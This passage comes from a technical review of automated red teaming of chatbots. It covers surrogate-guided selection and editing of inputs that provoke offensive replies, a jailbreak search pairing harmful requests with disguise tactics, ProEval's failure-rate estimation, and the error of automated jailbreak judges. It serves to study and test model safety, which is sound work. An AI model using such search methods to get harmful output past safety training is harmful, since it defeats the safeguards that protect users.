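| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% | about 6% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 41.3% | about 9% |
| DailyDialog | 72,000 | 2.4% | 6.1% | 37.9% | about 9% |
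| BAD | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% | about 79% |

The last column is estimated from the random failure rate. ConvAI2 contains about 1,300 failing lines, so even a perfect selector would find failures in only 6% of 20,000 queries. Guided selection found about two-thirds of those lines. Editing raised the share of queries that produced failures on this pool from 4.3% to 44.0%, mostly because it could create new failures while selection was running out of existing ones.

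Bloom is a fairer test of what editing adds, because selection found only about a quarter of the failing lines in that pool. Editing nearly quadrupled the failure rate that selection alone achieved. However, Lee and colleagues did not test guided edits to randomly chosen lines, so the experiments don't show how much the editor could achieve without the selector.

They also compared the method with language models that write new lines. One was fine-tuned on the pool lines that had caused failures. It reached 12.0% on Bloom with a Self-BLEU of 58.9, compared with 39.1% and 48.6 for selection with editing. This is a strong result for the Bayesian method, because the fine-tuning used the target's results for the entire pool, which took a million extra queries.

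The search was reasonably fast. On one graphics card, 20,000 queries on ConvAI2 took 3 hours with selection (about 0.5 seconds per query) and 13 hours with editing (about 2.3 seconds per query).

Results on other targets were similar, with some exceptions. On GODEL-large, another chatbot, selection with editing beat the fine-tuned model on four of five pools but did slightly worse on BAD, at 51.5% to 53.5%. Over 5,000 queries to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, the safety filter flagged 5.5% of images with random prompts, 27.6% with selection and 71.3% with editing.

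Edited lines can be awkward, so the same objective can include a term for fluency. On Empathetic Dialogues, adding this term to the selection-only version reduced average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) from 133 to 94 without reducing the failure rate.

### Ranking lines by their own offensiveness

A much simpler method is to score every line in the pool for offensiveness and test the most offensive ones first. It requires running a classifier on the whole pool but needs no surrogate and no extra queries to the target. Lee and colleagues also gave this score to their surrogate as a feature, alongside the sentence embedding. The table shows failure rates on BlenderBot-3B without editing.

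| Pool | Ranked by offensiveness | Guided selection | Guided selection with offensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| DailyDialog | 6.7% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| BAD | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% |

Without the offensiveness score, guided selection lost to this simple ranking on four of the six pools, and by a wide margin on OPT-66B. The repetition penalty probably isn't the reason, because the failures on OPT-66B were already almost three points less repetitive than the target, so the method would have been lowering the penalty. The surrogate seems not to have learned from the embeddings which lines were most offensive.

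With the score, guided selection matched or beat the ranking on every pool. The gains were tiny on the four conversation pools because the ranking had already found about three-quarters of their failing lines. On the two machine-written pools, where the ranking had missed many failing lines, guided selection found 27% and 59% more than the ranking did.

Tests on two chatbots built on GPT-3.5 give similar results. One, Friend chat, imitates a friend, and the other, Marv, is deliberately sarcastic. The tests used 5,000 queries on the BAD pool, too few to exhaust the failures in it.

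| Method | Friend chat | Marv |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 35.5% |
| Ranked by offensiveness | 40.8% | 85.4% |
| Guided selection | 40.4% | 76.3% |
| Guided selection with offensiveness score | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| Selection and editing | 64.2% | 82.8% |

On Marv, the ranking beat even editing, although Lee and colleagues did not report a version of editing that used the offensiveness score. They also did not report how much results varied between runs for either chatbot, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

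The chatbot tests also favour the ranking because the classifier scores the user's line and the reply together, so an offensive line can raise the score even if the reply is mild. But when GPT-3 continued a prompt and the scorer rated only the continuation, ranking the prompts by toxicity led to toxic continuations 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random prompts. Guided selection reached 50.6%, or 59.1% with the prompt's toxicity score as a feature. Unlike a fixed ranking, a surrogate can learn that a feature has little effect or even has the opposite effect to the one expected.

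### Pools without offensive lines

Failures caused by ordinary-looking lines are more informative than those caused by offensive ones, because most developers already expect offensive input to provoke offensive replies. Lee and colleagues repeated the BlenderBot-3B test after removing every line the classifier rated offensive. They also excluded offensive lines produced by the text-generation methods. Both guided methods in the table use the offensiveness score.

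| Method | Bloom | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ranked by offensiveness | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Guided selection | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Selection and editing | 15.6% | 21.2% |

Ranking still helps, because lines just below the cut-off are more likely to cause failures than completely harmless ones. Guided selection had twice the failure rate of ranking on Bloom and tied with it on ConvAI2. The tie is again weak evidence about the surrogate, because a perfect selector could have reached at most about 5% on the filtered ConvAI2 pool.

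Editing had the highest failure rate on both pools, at 15.6% and 21.2%, but these rates were far lower than the 41.2% and 45.0% it reached with offensive lines allowed. This suggests that more than half of its failures in the unrestricted test depended on offensive user lines. The lower rates are better estimates of how often the method finds harmless-looking lines that produce a bad response.

The Bayesian method also outperformed random sampling and ranking in the same test on GODEL-large. The comparison with text-generating models is unusable because the published figures for those models are identical to the BlenderBot-3B figures, including every standard deviation, and were probably copied by mistake.

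### Tests on newer models

All these targets are obsolete, since much more capable systems have replaced BlenderBot-3B and the GPT-3.5 chatbots. Developers also put far more effort into training newer chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so the failure rates and the advantage of editing could be very different today.

No replication of Bayesian red teaming on a current chatbot appears to have been published. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for automated red teaming, lists Bayesian optimisation among existing approaches but tests only attackers trained by reinforcement learning. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) attacks a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its listed baselines are several reinforcement-learning methods and Rainbow Teaming, which varies attacks by style and topic. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) abbreviates its method as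 BRT, as Bayesian red teaming does, but the method is unrelated and based on tree search.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests the most closely related method. It searches for *jailbreaks*, harmful requests worded to get past a chatbot's safety training. The pool contains 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for disguising them. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities.

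In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations. A small neural network, the surrogate, uses sentence embeddings shortened to ten numbers per text to predict how likely each combination is to succeed, and Thompson sampling picks one. An attacking language model turns this combination into a message for the target, a classifier judges the reply, and the surrogate learns from the result. The surrogate therefore predicts from the instructions given to the attacking model, not from the message the target receives. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

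Zymet and colleagues compared this with random combinations over 10,000 trials. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded under two settings, one favouring exploration and the other favouring combinations with high predicted success.

| Target | Random | More exploration | Less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

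Guided selection helped on all three targets, including the one where random attacks rarely worked. The setting with more exploration used the same value for every target and raised success rates by 35% to 76%. The setting with less exploration raised them twofold to fivefold, but Zymet and colleagues used a different value for Mistral than for the Llama models. If they chose those values after seeing results on the same targets, a tester facing a new target should expect a smaller gain.

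These results support selecting texts with a surrogate on models from 2023 and 2024, but the experiments did not include a Gaussian process or word-by-word editing. Huang and colleagues use a Gaussian process to look for failures in newer models, and start it with results from other models instead of a few random queries.

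## Learning from earlier models' failures and writing new tests

By the time a developer tests a new model on a standard benchmark, many other models have usually answered the same questions. Their mistakes show which questions are hard and which ones models tend to get wrong together. ProEval, which Huang and colleagues published in April 2026, builds a Gaussian process surrogate from these old results, so it can make useful predictions before the first query to the new model. ProEval then uses the surrogate to estimate the new model's failure rate and to find or write questions that the model gets wrong.

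### From a score table to a covariance

With failures coded as 1 and successes as 0, the prior mean for a question is the share of earlier models that failed it. With N earlier models, the covariance between questions i and j is

k(i, j) = Σₘ (yₘᵢ − ȳᵢ)(yₘⱼ − ȳⱼ) / (N − 1)

Here yₘᵢ is model m's score on question i, and ȳᵢ is the average score on that question. The covariance is positive when the same models tend to fail both questions. Huang and colleagues call a question's list of centred scores its *score features*. A linear kernel on these features gives exactly the covariance above.

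The table shows an invented example with four earlier models, A to D.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Prior mean | Covariance with 1 | with 2 | with 3 | with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

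If a new model fails question 2 and the noise variance is 1/6, the predicted score rises from 0.25 to 0.70 on question 2 and from 0.50 to 0.80 on question 1. It falls from 0.50 to 0.20 on question 3.

The prediction for question 4 stays at zero with no uncertainty, because every earlier model got it right. Even a failure on question 4 would not change this prediction. Score features can therefore point to questions that some earlier models got wrong, but not to a weakness that no earlier model had.

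They also require every earlier model to have answered every question. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes a way around this, which compares models by their embedded responses even if they answered different questions. ProEval's own alternative is to compare the questions by their text, in one of two ways:

- *Raw embeddings* come straight from an OpenAI embedding model. The kernel is a Matérn kernel, a relative of the squared-exponential kernel that allows rougher functions. In most of the tests, the prior mean still comes from other models' scores, so only the covariance depends on the text.
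- *Tuned embeddings* pass through a small extra neural network. Huang and colleagues train it to make the old scores as probable as possible, which should bring together questions that models tend to fail together.

### Estimating a failure rate by Bayesian quadrature

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the share of tested questions that the target fails. *Bayesian quadrature* instead averages the surrogate's predictions over all M questions, including the untested ones:

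estimated rate = (1/M) Σⱼ μ(xⱼ)

variance of the estimate = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where μ and k are the surrogate's mean and covariance after the queries so far. ProEval picks the question x whose result would reduce this variance most. The reduction is

[Σⱼ k(xⱼ, x)]² / (M² (k(x, x) + σ²))

where σ² is the noise variance.

In the example, the estimate before any query is 31%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Querying question 2 would remove 60% of the variance. Querying question 1 or 3 would remove only 22%, even though their outcomes are individually more uncertain, because models that fail question 1 tend to pass question 3, so knowing either result barely changes the average. Querying question 2 would change the estimate to 42.5% if the target fails and 27.5% if it passes.

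*Active Surrogate Estimators*, by Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, had already estimated a model's error from a surrogate's predictions. ProEval adds the step of learning the surrogate's prior from other models. Unlike estimates from importance weighting, which corrects for how the tester chose the questions, these estimates are only as accurate as the surrogate.

Huang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and bound its error, but the proof assumes far more earlier models than queries. The bound fails unless there are at least three more earlier models than queries. The experiments had at most 15 earlier models and often used 15 or more queries, so the guarantee mostly did not apply. It could apply during development, when a company may have scores for hundreds of versions of the same model.

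### Results at a 1% budget

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 questions, with a limit of 1% of each benchmark, or 7 to 20 queries. On the four safety benchmarks, the models acted as graders and failed when they disagreed with human labels. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each estimate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate and its failure rate on the whole benchmark.

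| Benchmark | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Tuned embeddings | Score features, random questions | Score features, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of chats) | 10.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (safety of images) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
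| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (law questions) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 6.2 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat (toxic requests) | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 6.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Score features beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. They also did so when Huang and colleagues treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as a new model with no past results of its own. Raw embeddings beat random sampling on only two benchmarks, GSM8K and Jigsaw, and tuned embeddings beat it on four.

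Most of the gain came from the other models' scores. Choosing the questions actively reduced the average error from 2.7 to 1.5 points with score features, but raised it from 9.2 to 10.6 with raw embeddings and from 5.6 to 7.3 with tuned ones. If the covariance is wrong, active selection may choose less informative questions.

In their conference summary, Huang and colleagues claim up to 65 times fewer queries than other methods. This compares the queries each method needs to come within one percentage point of the true rate, and with score features, one or two were often enough. A single right or wrong answer carries too little information to produce such an accurate estimate, so the earlier models' average must already have been close. The published tables don't include an estimate from that average alone, which would show how much the queries added.

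Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an unusually bad case for raw embeddings. Across all 16 targets, raw embeddings had a lower error than random sampling in 94 of 140 comparisons, tuned embeddings in 92, and score features in 116. But each comparison used one guided run and the average error of five random runs. If errors follow a bell curve, a single random run would have a below-average error about 57% of the time, or in about 80 of the 140 comparisons. Compared with that baseline, score features were clearly useful, while both kinds of embeddings were only slightly better than chance.

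### How much text similarity predicts

Two problems about buying apples can have nearly the same embedding even if one needs a single subtraction and the other has a misleading extra condition. In a small test on StrategyQA with 50 queries, the estimates from four embedding models were off by 4.3 to 9.0 points, and the largest models did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about 17% of randomly selected questions. Estimating that rate from 50 random queries would give an average error of about 4.3 points, so only the best embedding model matched random sampling.

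Huang and colleagues also embedded the target's written reasoning along with the question. One way of combining the two reduced the error on six of seven benchmarks, including ToxicChat, where it fell from 12.5 points to 0.1. But this reasoning exists only after the target has answered, so the method reduces the amount of grading but not the number of queries.

Embeddings work better when the surrogate has many more results from the target itself. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. It then looked for *hidden failures*, which are prompts that produced no failure in those five runs but at least one in 150 further runs. Of the prompts with no failures in the first five runs, 16% were hidden failures for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma.

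They trained a set of decision trees on the first five runs, using embeddings and simple linguistic features, and ranked the apparently safe prompts by predicted risk. In the top tenth, hidden failures were 2.54 times as common as average for Qwen and 1.87 times as common for Gemma. When scoring each prompt, they excluded prompts with the same intent from the training data, so near-copies do not explain the result.

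A much simpler ranking, which counted how many of a prompt's 20 nearest neighbours had failed in the first five runs, did nearly as well. Its top tenth had 2.31 and 1.82 times the average share of hidden failures. Text similarity therefore helps predict failures, but these rankings used more than 28,000 runs of each target, compared with at most 20 for ProEval. The automated judge also agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 checked responses, so the ranking may partly predict the judge's mistakes.

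### Unsuitable source models

*Negative transfer* occurs when data from other models makes the estimate worse. The clearest case is Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, where score features gave an error of 29.8 points, against 6.3 for random sampling. Gemma's pattern of mistakes differs from most of the other models', so their results poorly predicted which questions it would fail.

To avoid this, ProEval groups models that made similar mistakes on other benchmarks and learns only from those in the target's group. This grouping requires the target's results on those other benchmarks, which do not count toward the 1% budget. ProEval gives no estimate if fewer than three source models remain.

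Huang and colleagues compared ways of choosing source models in 78 tests with 20 queries each:

| Source models | Tests with an estimate | Average error (points) | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the target | 78 | 2.77 | 1.31 |
| Those in the target's group | 78 | 3.94 | 1.25 |
| Those in the target's group, if there are at least three | 61 | 2.74 | 1.09 |

Grouping alone raised the average error because it sometimes left too few models to learn from. The 17 tests that ProEval would skip had an average error of about 8 points. Skipping them brings the average back to almost exactly what it is when using every model and skipping no tests. Huang and colleagues recommend grouping for its lower median error, but using all the models seems nearly as good and much simpler.

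The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku on DICES suggest that choosing questions actively does not help when the group of earlier models is too small. With score features, the error was 11.7 points whether the questions were chosen actively or at random, and rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 made no difference. This would happen if the prior came from a single earlier model, because one model gives no covariance between questions, so the target's answers cannot change the predictions for other questions.

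Predictions can also become less accurate when the target is better than every model in the table. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of predicting benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Taking a random sample of questions and using regression to predict the missing scores beat most of the methods that select questions carefully. All the methods became markedly less accurate for models stronger than those they had learned from, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that consistently beat this average, but the gains were modest.

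They did not test ProEval, which came later, and no independent test of it appears to have been published. ProEval's own experiments don't answer the objection, because the source models could be newer than the target. For example, the models available for predicting GPT-5.1's mistakes included GPT-5.2. A developer testing a new frontier model has no successor to learn from. A fairer test would use only models released before the target.

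### Selecting, writing and choosing topics

Score features cannot help with newly written questions, because no earlier model has answered them. Huang and colleagues therefore used embeddings in all their searches for failures, which came in three versions:

1. *Select from a pool.* The restricted variance rule picks the most uncertain question among those that the surrogate predicts will fail.
2. *Write new questions.* The same rule picks a few *anchors* from the pool, and a language model writes a new question that follows their reasoning pattern.
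3. *Choose a topic first.* New questions written from anchors about counting apples tend to be about counting apples too. ProEval therefore sorts the pool into topics, picks one, and asks the language model to move the anchors' reasoning pattern into it.

It picks topics with UCB1, a standard rule for the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a player must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. After n tests, of which nₖ were on topic k, each topic gets the score

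failure rate on topic k so far + √(2 ln n / nₖ)

and the highest score wins. The second term favours topics with few tests. After 100 tests, a topic with 4 failures in 8 tests scores 1.57, and one with 1 failure in 5 tests scores 1.56. The rule therefore gives a topic where half the questions fail only slightly more attention than one where a fifth do, so it mainly spreads the tests out.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) also guides the choice of subject, but uses a Gaussian process over embeddings of capability descriptions, such as "linear equations". This method assumes that a model's score changes smoothly between similar descriptions. ProEval's results with raw embeddings are a reason to check that assumption on each target.

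### Failures found with 100 tests

The target in the main experiment was again Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions. Each run had 100 tests. The table shows the percentage of tests the target failed and the average number needed to find the first failure.

| Method | StrategyQA: failed | First failure | GSM8K: failed | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the pool | 17.3% | 9.3 | 7.0% | 11.7 |
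| Guided selection, raw embeddings | 48.0% | 3.0 | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| Guided selection, tuned embeddings | 46.0% | 4.0 | 28.0% | 4.0 |
| New questions, no anchors | 30.3% | 3.7 | 7.3% | 27.0 |
| New questions, random topics | 20.0% | 4.3 | 5.3% | 17.3 |
| New questions, random anchors | 22.3% | 4.3 | 6.3% | 27.3 |
| New questions, guided anchors, raw | 40.3% | 3.0 | 27.7% | 4.3 |
| New questions, guided anchors, tuned | 33.0% | 2.0 | 20.7% | 7.7 |
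| Guided anchors and topics, raw | 26.0% | 4.3 | 31.3% | 3.3 |
| Guided anchors and topics, tuned | 33.0% | 4.7 | 20.7% | 6.7 |

Huang and colleagues say they averaged over ten runs, but every figure ends in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of three runs would. The two tuned versions that write questions also have identical failure rates on both tasks, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

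Guided selection found about three to four times as many failures as random selection, even with raw embeddings, which had estimated failure rates poorly. The two results can be compatible. If the surrogate's prior mean again came from other models' scores, the surrogate could have found hard questions without using text similarity. Ranking the pool by how many earlier models failed each question would be a simple check, but the experiments did not include it.

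Random anchors are the most useful control for the written questions because they show whether the choice of anchors matters. On StrategyQA, the failure rate was 22.3% with random anchors and 40.3% with guided anchors using raw embeddings, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 300 tests each. The rise on GSM8K, from 6.3% to 27.7%, is larger but harder to interpret, because the instructions also differed. The language model was told to mimic the examples' reasoning pattern when given guided anchors, but only to write a similar problem when given random ones.

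On StrategyQA, questions written without anchors had a higher failure rate (30.3%) than those written with guided anchors and topics using raw embeddings (26.0%). Repetition may explain this, because the questions written without anchors were by far the most alike. In further tests with four other targets and five other question writers, the guided versions always found at least 2.4 times as many failures as unguided writing. On GPT-5, guided anchors raised the failure rate in mathematics from 3.2% to 20.5%.

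*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reports a gain of similar size for AI meeting assistants. Its method adjusts new questions using an evaluator's feedback, and it found 2.5 times as many failures as random probing. Failures transferred between its three targets better in some directions than in others, so an anchor that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

### Measuring the variety of the tests

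ProEval measures variety in two ways. *Topic entropy* shows how evenly the tests cover the topics. It uses the same formula as Margin J in the image tests, with topics in place of the 20 score bins. With four topics, an even split gives 100%, while a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives 68%.

*Embedding diversity* is calculated from the matrix of similarities between the tests' embeddings. The score is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, divided by the number of tests and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Near-duplicate tests lower the determinant, as they do in the batches of Bayesian red teaming.

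Guided selection from the pool had a topic entropy of 65% to 79% and an embedding diversity of 0.70 to 0.75. Guided writing raised these to at least 95% and 0.94. Adding the topic rule made little difference, since entropy was already above 95% without it.

Huang and colleagues combine the measures into an overall score, equal to half the topic entropy plus a quarter of the embedding diversity. They describe 0.90 as a high score, but the formula cannot give more than 0.75. Guided anchors and topics scored 0.74 on StrategyQA, which is therefore almost the maximum. Random anchors scored the same, so the guidance found more failures without reducing variety.

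These figures probably describe all the tests, not just the failures. Huang and colleagues say they measured embedding diversity on 100 samples per method, but at a failure rate of 6.3%, even ten runs of 100 tests would produce only 63 failures, too few to supply the 100 samples. So the tests could be varied even if many of them expose the same mistake.

### Do the new questions have correct answers?

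When a language model writes both a question and its answer key, an apparent failure can be a mistake in the key. Four of the ProEval researchers independently solved 80 generated questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro's answer was right for 72. On the other eight, the target model gave the same wrong answer as Gemini five times, a different wrong answer twice and the right answer once.

The five shared mistakes were wrongly counted as passes, and the one right answer as a failure. The reported failure rate was therefore slightly too low in this sample, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it is a lower bound. But eight questions are too few to establish that. The sample also mixed guided and unguided questions, so it doesn't show whether guided writing produces more faulty questions.

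The paper's examples suggest that it might. Two of the five mathematical failures it prints for guided writing are questions with no possible answer. In one, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 3.75 wrong answers. In the other, the clues about two people's ages contradict each other. A third question is about how much of a rug four square panels leave uncovered, but it doesn't give the size of the squares.

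Huang and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods remain fair because the same model wrote all the questions. That holds only if every method produces the same share of faulty questions. Anchors that push the model toward more complicated problems could easily increase that share, and some of the apparent gain in mathematics would then come from faulty questions.

ProEval relies on the question writer to solve its own problem before giving the answer. *SEAM* (2026), which tests whether models describe things that are not in an image, uses a separate verifier to reject faulty questions. Two people reviewed 900 of its questions and found that 95.1% of those the verifier approved were valid. SEAM also learns from the target's replies. For one beach photograph, it first asked about an absent beach chair, and the target was not fooled. After revising its rule, it asked about a kiteboard,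 which was also absent but more plausible because the picture showed a kite, and the target described it as if it were there.

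## How far the reported failures can be trusted

A wrong answer key can make a correct answer look like a failure. Scorers that judge open-ended replies also mark some correct replies as failures. These errors distort the results more when real failures are rarer.

### Scorer error when failures are rare

Suppose a target fails on 1% of 10,000 inputs, and the scorer catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 2% of the sound outputs. It flags 90 real failures and 198 sound outputs, so only 31% of its 288 flags are correct. If the target failed on half of the inputs, 98% of the same scorer's flags would be correct.

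Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected share of flagged outputs as

flagged share = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of failures that the scorer catches, and FPR is the share of sound outputs that it flags. In the example, the flagged share is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. A tester who knows TPR and FPR can solve for α, but a small error in FPR can cause a large error in the result. If the tester assumes an FPR of 2% and it is really 2.5%, a true failure rate of 1% comes out as 1.6%.

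Scorer error can also make two equally safe targets look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of sound outputs on the first target, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

### Measured error in red-teaming judges

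*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One test used 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. People had labelled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but the published figures imply that 30 of the 85 replies it flagged as jailbreaks were flagged wrongly. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It flagged 77 replies, 10 of them wrongly.

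In this dataset, where 22% of the replies were real jailbreaks, 87% of the replies JADES flagged were real jailbreaks. If only 1% of the replies were real jailbreaks, the same error rates would reduce that share to 19%. JADES's developers also created the other dataset in the comparison, although JADES did best on both.

Automated judges also miss real failures. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teaming specialists labelled 600 jailbreak attempts on four models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall, with rates ranging from 11.4% in the cyber category to 33% in biology. Its false positive rate was at most 4.6% on any model. Misses are more harmful in a guided search, because the surrogate is trained on the low scores and then predicts that similar inputs are safe.

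*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results, with four judges only slightly more accurate than chance on average. The test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Another judge had already flagged all of them, which removed the obvious refusals, so the result does not describe how judges perform on ordinary outputs. It is more relevant to a search that keeps only high-scoring outputs.

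The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 of these flagged outputs. The paper lists 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but swaps their percentages. It also says that outputs became less common as the harm rating rose, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, only 22% of the flags were correct.

### How a search collects the scorer's mistakes

A surrogate learns to predict the score, whether or not the score is right. In the first example, even a surrogate that predicted the scorer perfectly would lead the search to the 288 flagged inputs, 198 of which are not real failures. The share of real failures could fall below 31% if the scorer's mistakes have a common feature that is easy to learn, such as a word that the classifier treats as an insult.

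Editing can also move the search toward lines that the scorer misjudges more often. The classifier that Lee and colleagues used flagged 0.8% of random lines from the Bloom pool, so its false positive rate on those lines can't have been much higher. That doesn't limit its false positive rate on edited lines, 39.1% of which it flagged.

Drawing many replies also makes a false flag more likely. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of sound replies, and its mistakes are independent, 100 sound replies have an 87% chance of producing at least one false flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed.

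### Human checks and second scorers

People can check the flags directly. In the example, labelling a random 100 of the 288 flags would estimate the share of real failures to within about 7 percentage points. This would not reveal the 10 failures that the scorer missed, which are among the 9,712 unflagged outputs. A random sample of 300 unflagged outputs would contain none of them about three times in four.

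Human labels also depend on what counts as a failure. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an output as harmful if the target tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A tester interested in practical harm would count fewer failures.

A second scorer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates but its errors are independent, counting only the outputs that both scorers flag leaves 81 real failures and about four false ones, so 95% are real. But if the second scorer repeats half of the first's false flags, fewer than half of the outputs flagged by both are real failures.

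Judges share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges made mistakes independently, their accuracy on those outputs would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request before counting it as a success. If 31% of flags are real and their errors are independent, five flags include at least one real failure 84% of the time. Five nearly identical outputs would be much weaker evidence, because the scorer could be making the same mistake on each.

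### Why guided queries give a biased failure rate

The failure rate among guided queries can overstate the target's failure rate, even with a perfect scorer. A search might find 60 failures in 300 queries, a rate of 20%, when the whole pool holds only 100 failures in 10,000 inputs, or 1%. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) confirmed this bias on image classifiers in *Active Testing*. When they chose the tests that the classifier was least sure about and took a plain average, they clearly overestimated its error.

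*Importance weighting* corrects the bias by weighting each result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Suppose a surrogate marks 400 of the 10,000 inputs as suspicious, including 90 of the 100 failures. The tester queries a random 270 of the suspicious inputs and a random 30 of the other 9,600. Each failure found in the suspicious group then counts as 400/270, or about 1.5, failures, and each one found outside it counts as 9,600/30, or 320. On average, the weighted count equals the true total of 100 failures.

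Individual estimates vary widely around the average. In 97% of such searches, none of the 30 queries outside the suspicious group produces a failure, and the estimated failure rate is about 0.9%. In most of the others, exactly one does, and the estimate is about 4%.

| How the tester spends 300 queries | Failures found on average | Relative standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 57% |
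| 270 suspicious, 30 others | 61 | 57% |
| 150 suspicious, 150 others | 34 | 27% |

Using 90% of the queries on suspicious inputs finds 20 times as many failures as random testing but estimates the failure rate no better. Splitting the queries evenly between suspicious and random inputs halves the error in the estimated failure rate but finds about half as many failures.

### The LURE estimator

In that example, the tester fixed the selection probabilities in advance. A guided search changes them after each result and normally queries each input only once. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case, and Kossen and colleagues applied them to testing. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, is

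estimated rate = (1/n) Σₘ vₘyₘ

vₘ = 1 + ((N − n)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Here N is the number of inputs in the pool, n is the number of queries, yₘ is the score of the m-th query, and qₘ is the probability that the search would select it at that step. Under random sampling, every weight is 1 and LURE is the ordinary average. With 300 queries from a pool of 10,000, the first query gets a weight of 0.13 if it was ten times as likely to be selected as under random sampling, and 9.7 if it was a tenth as likely.

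Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE is unbiased if every unqueried input has some chance of being picked at every step. Most acquisition rules break this condition because they always pick the highest-ranked input. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are failures and a rule can never pick 40 of them, LURE's estimate of the failure rate averages 0.6% instead of 1%.

One remedy is to pick an input at random in some rounds, for example 10% of them. In a pool of 10,000, this gives the highest-ranked inputs weights of at most 0.03 and the others weights of about 10, so the estimate depends almost entirely on about 30 random queries out of 300. Drawing every query at random, but with higher probabilities for riskier inputs, makes better use of the query budget.

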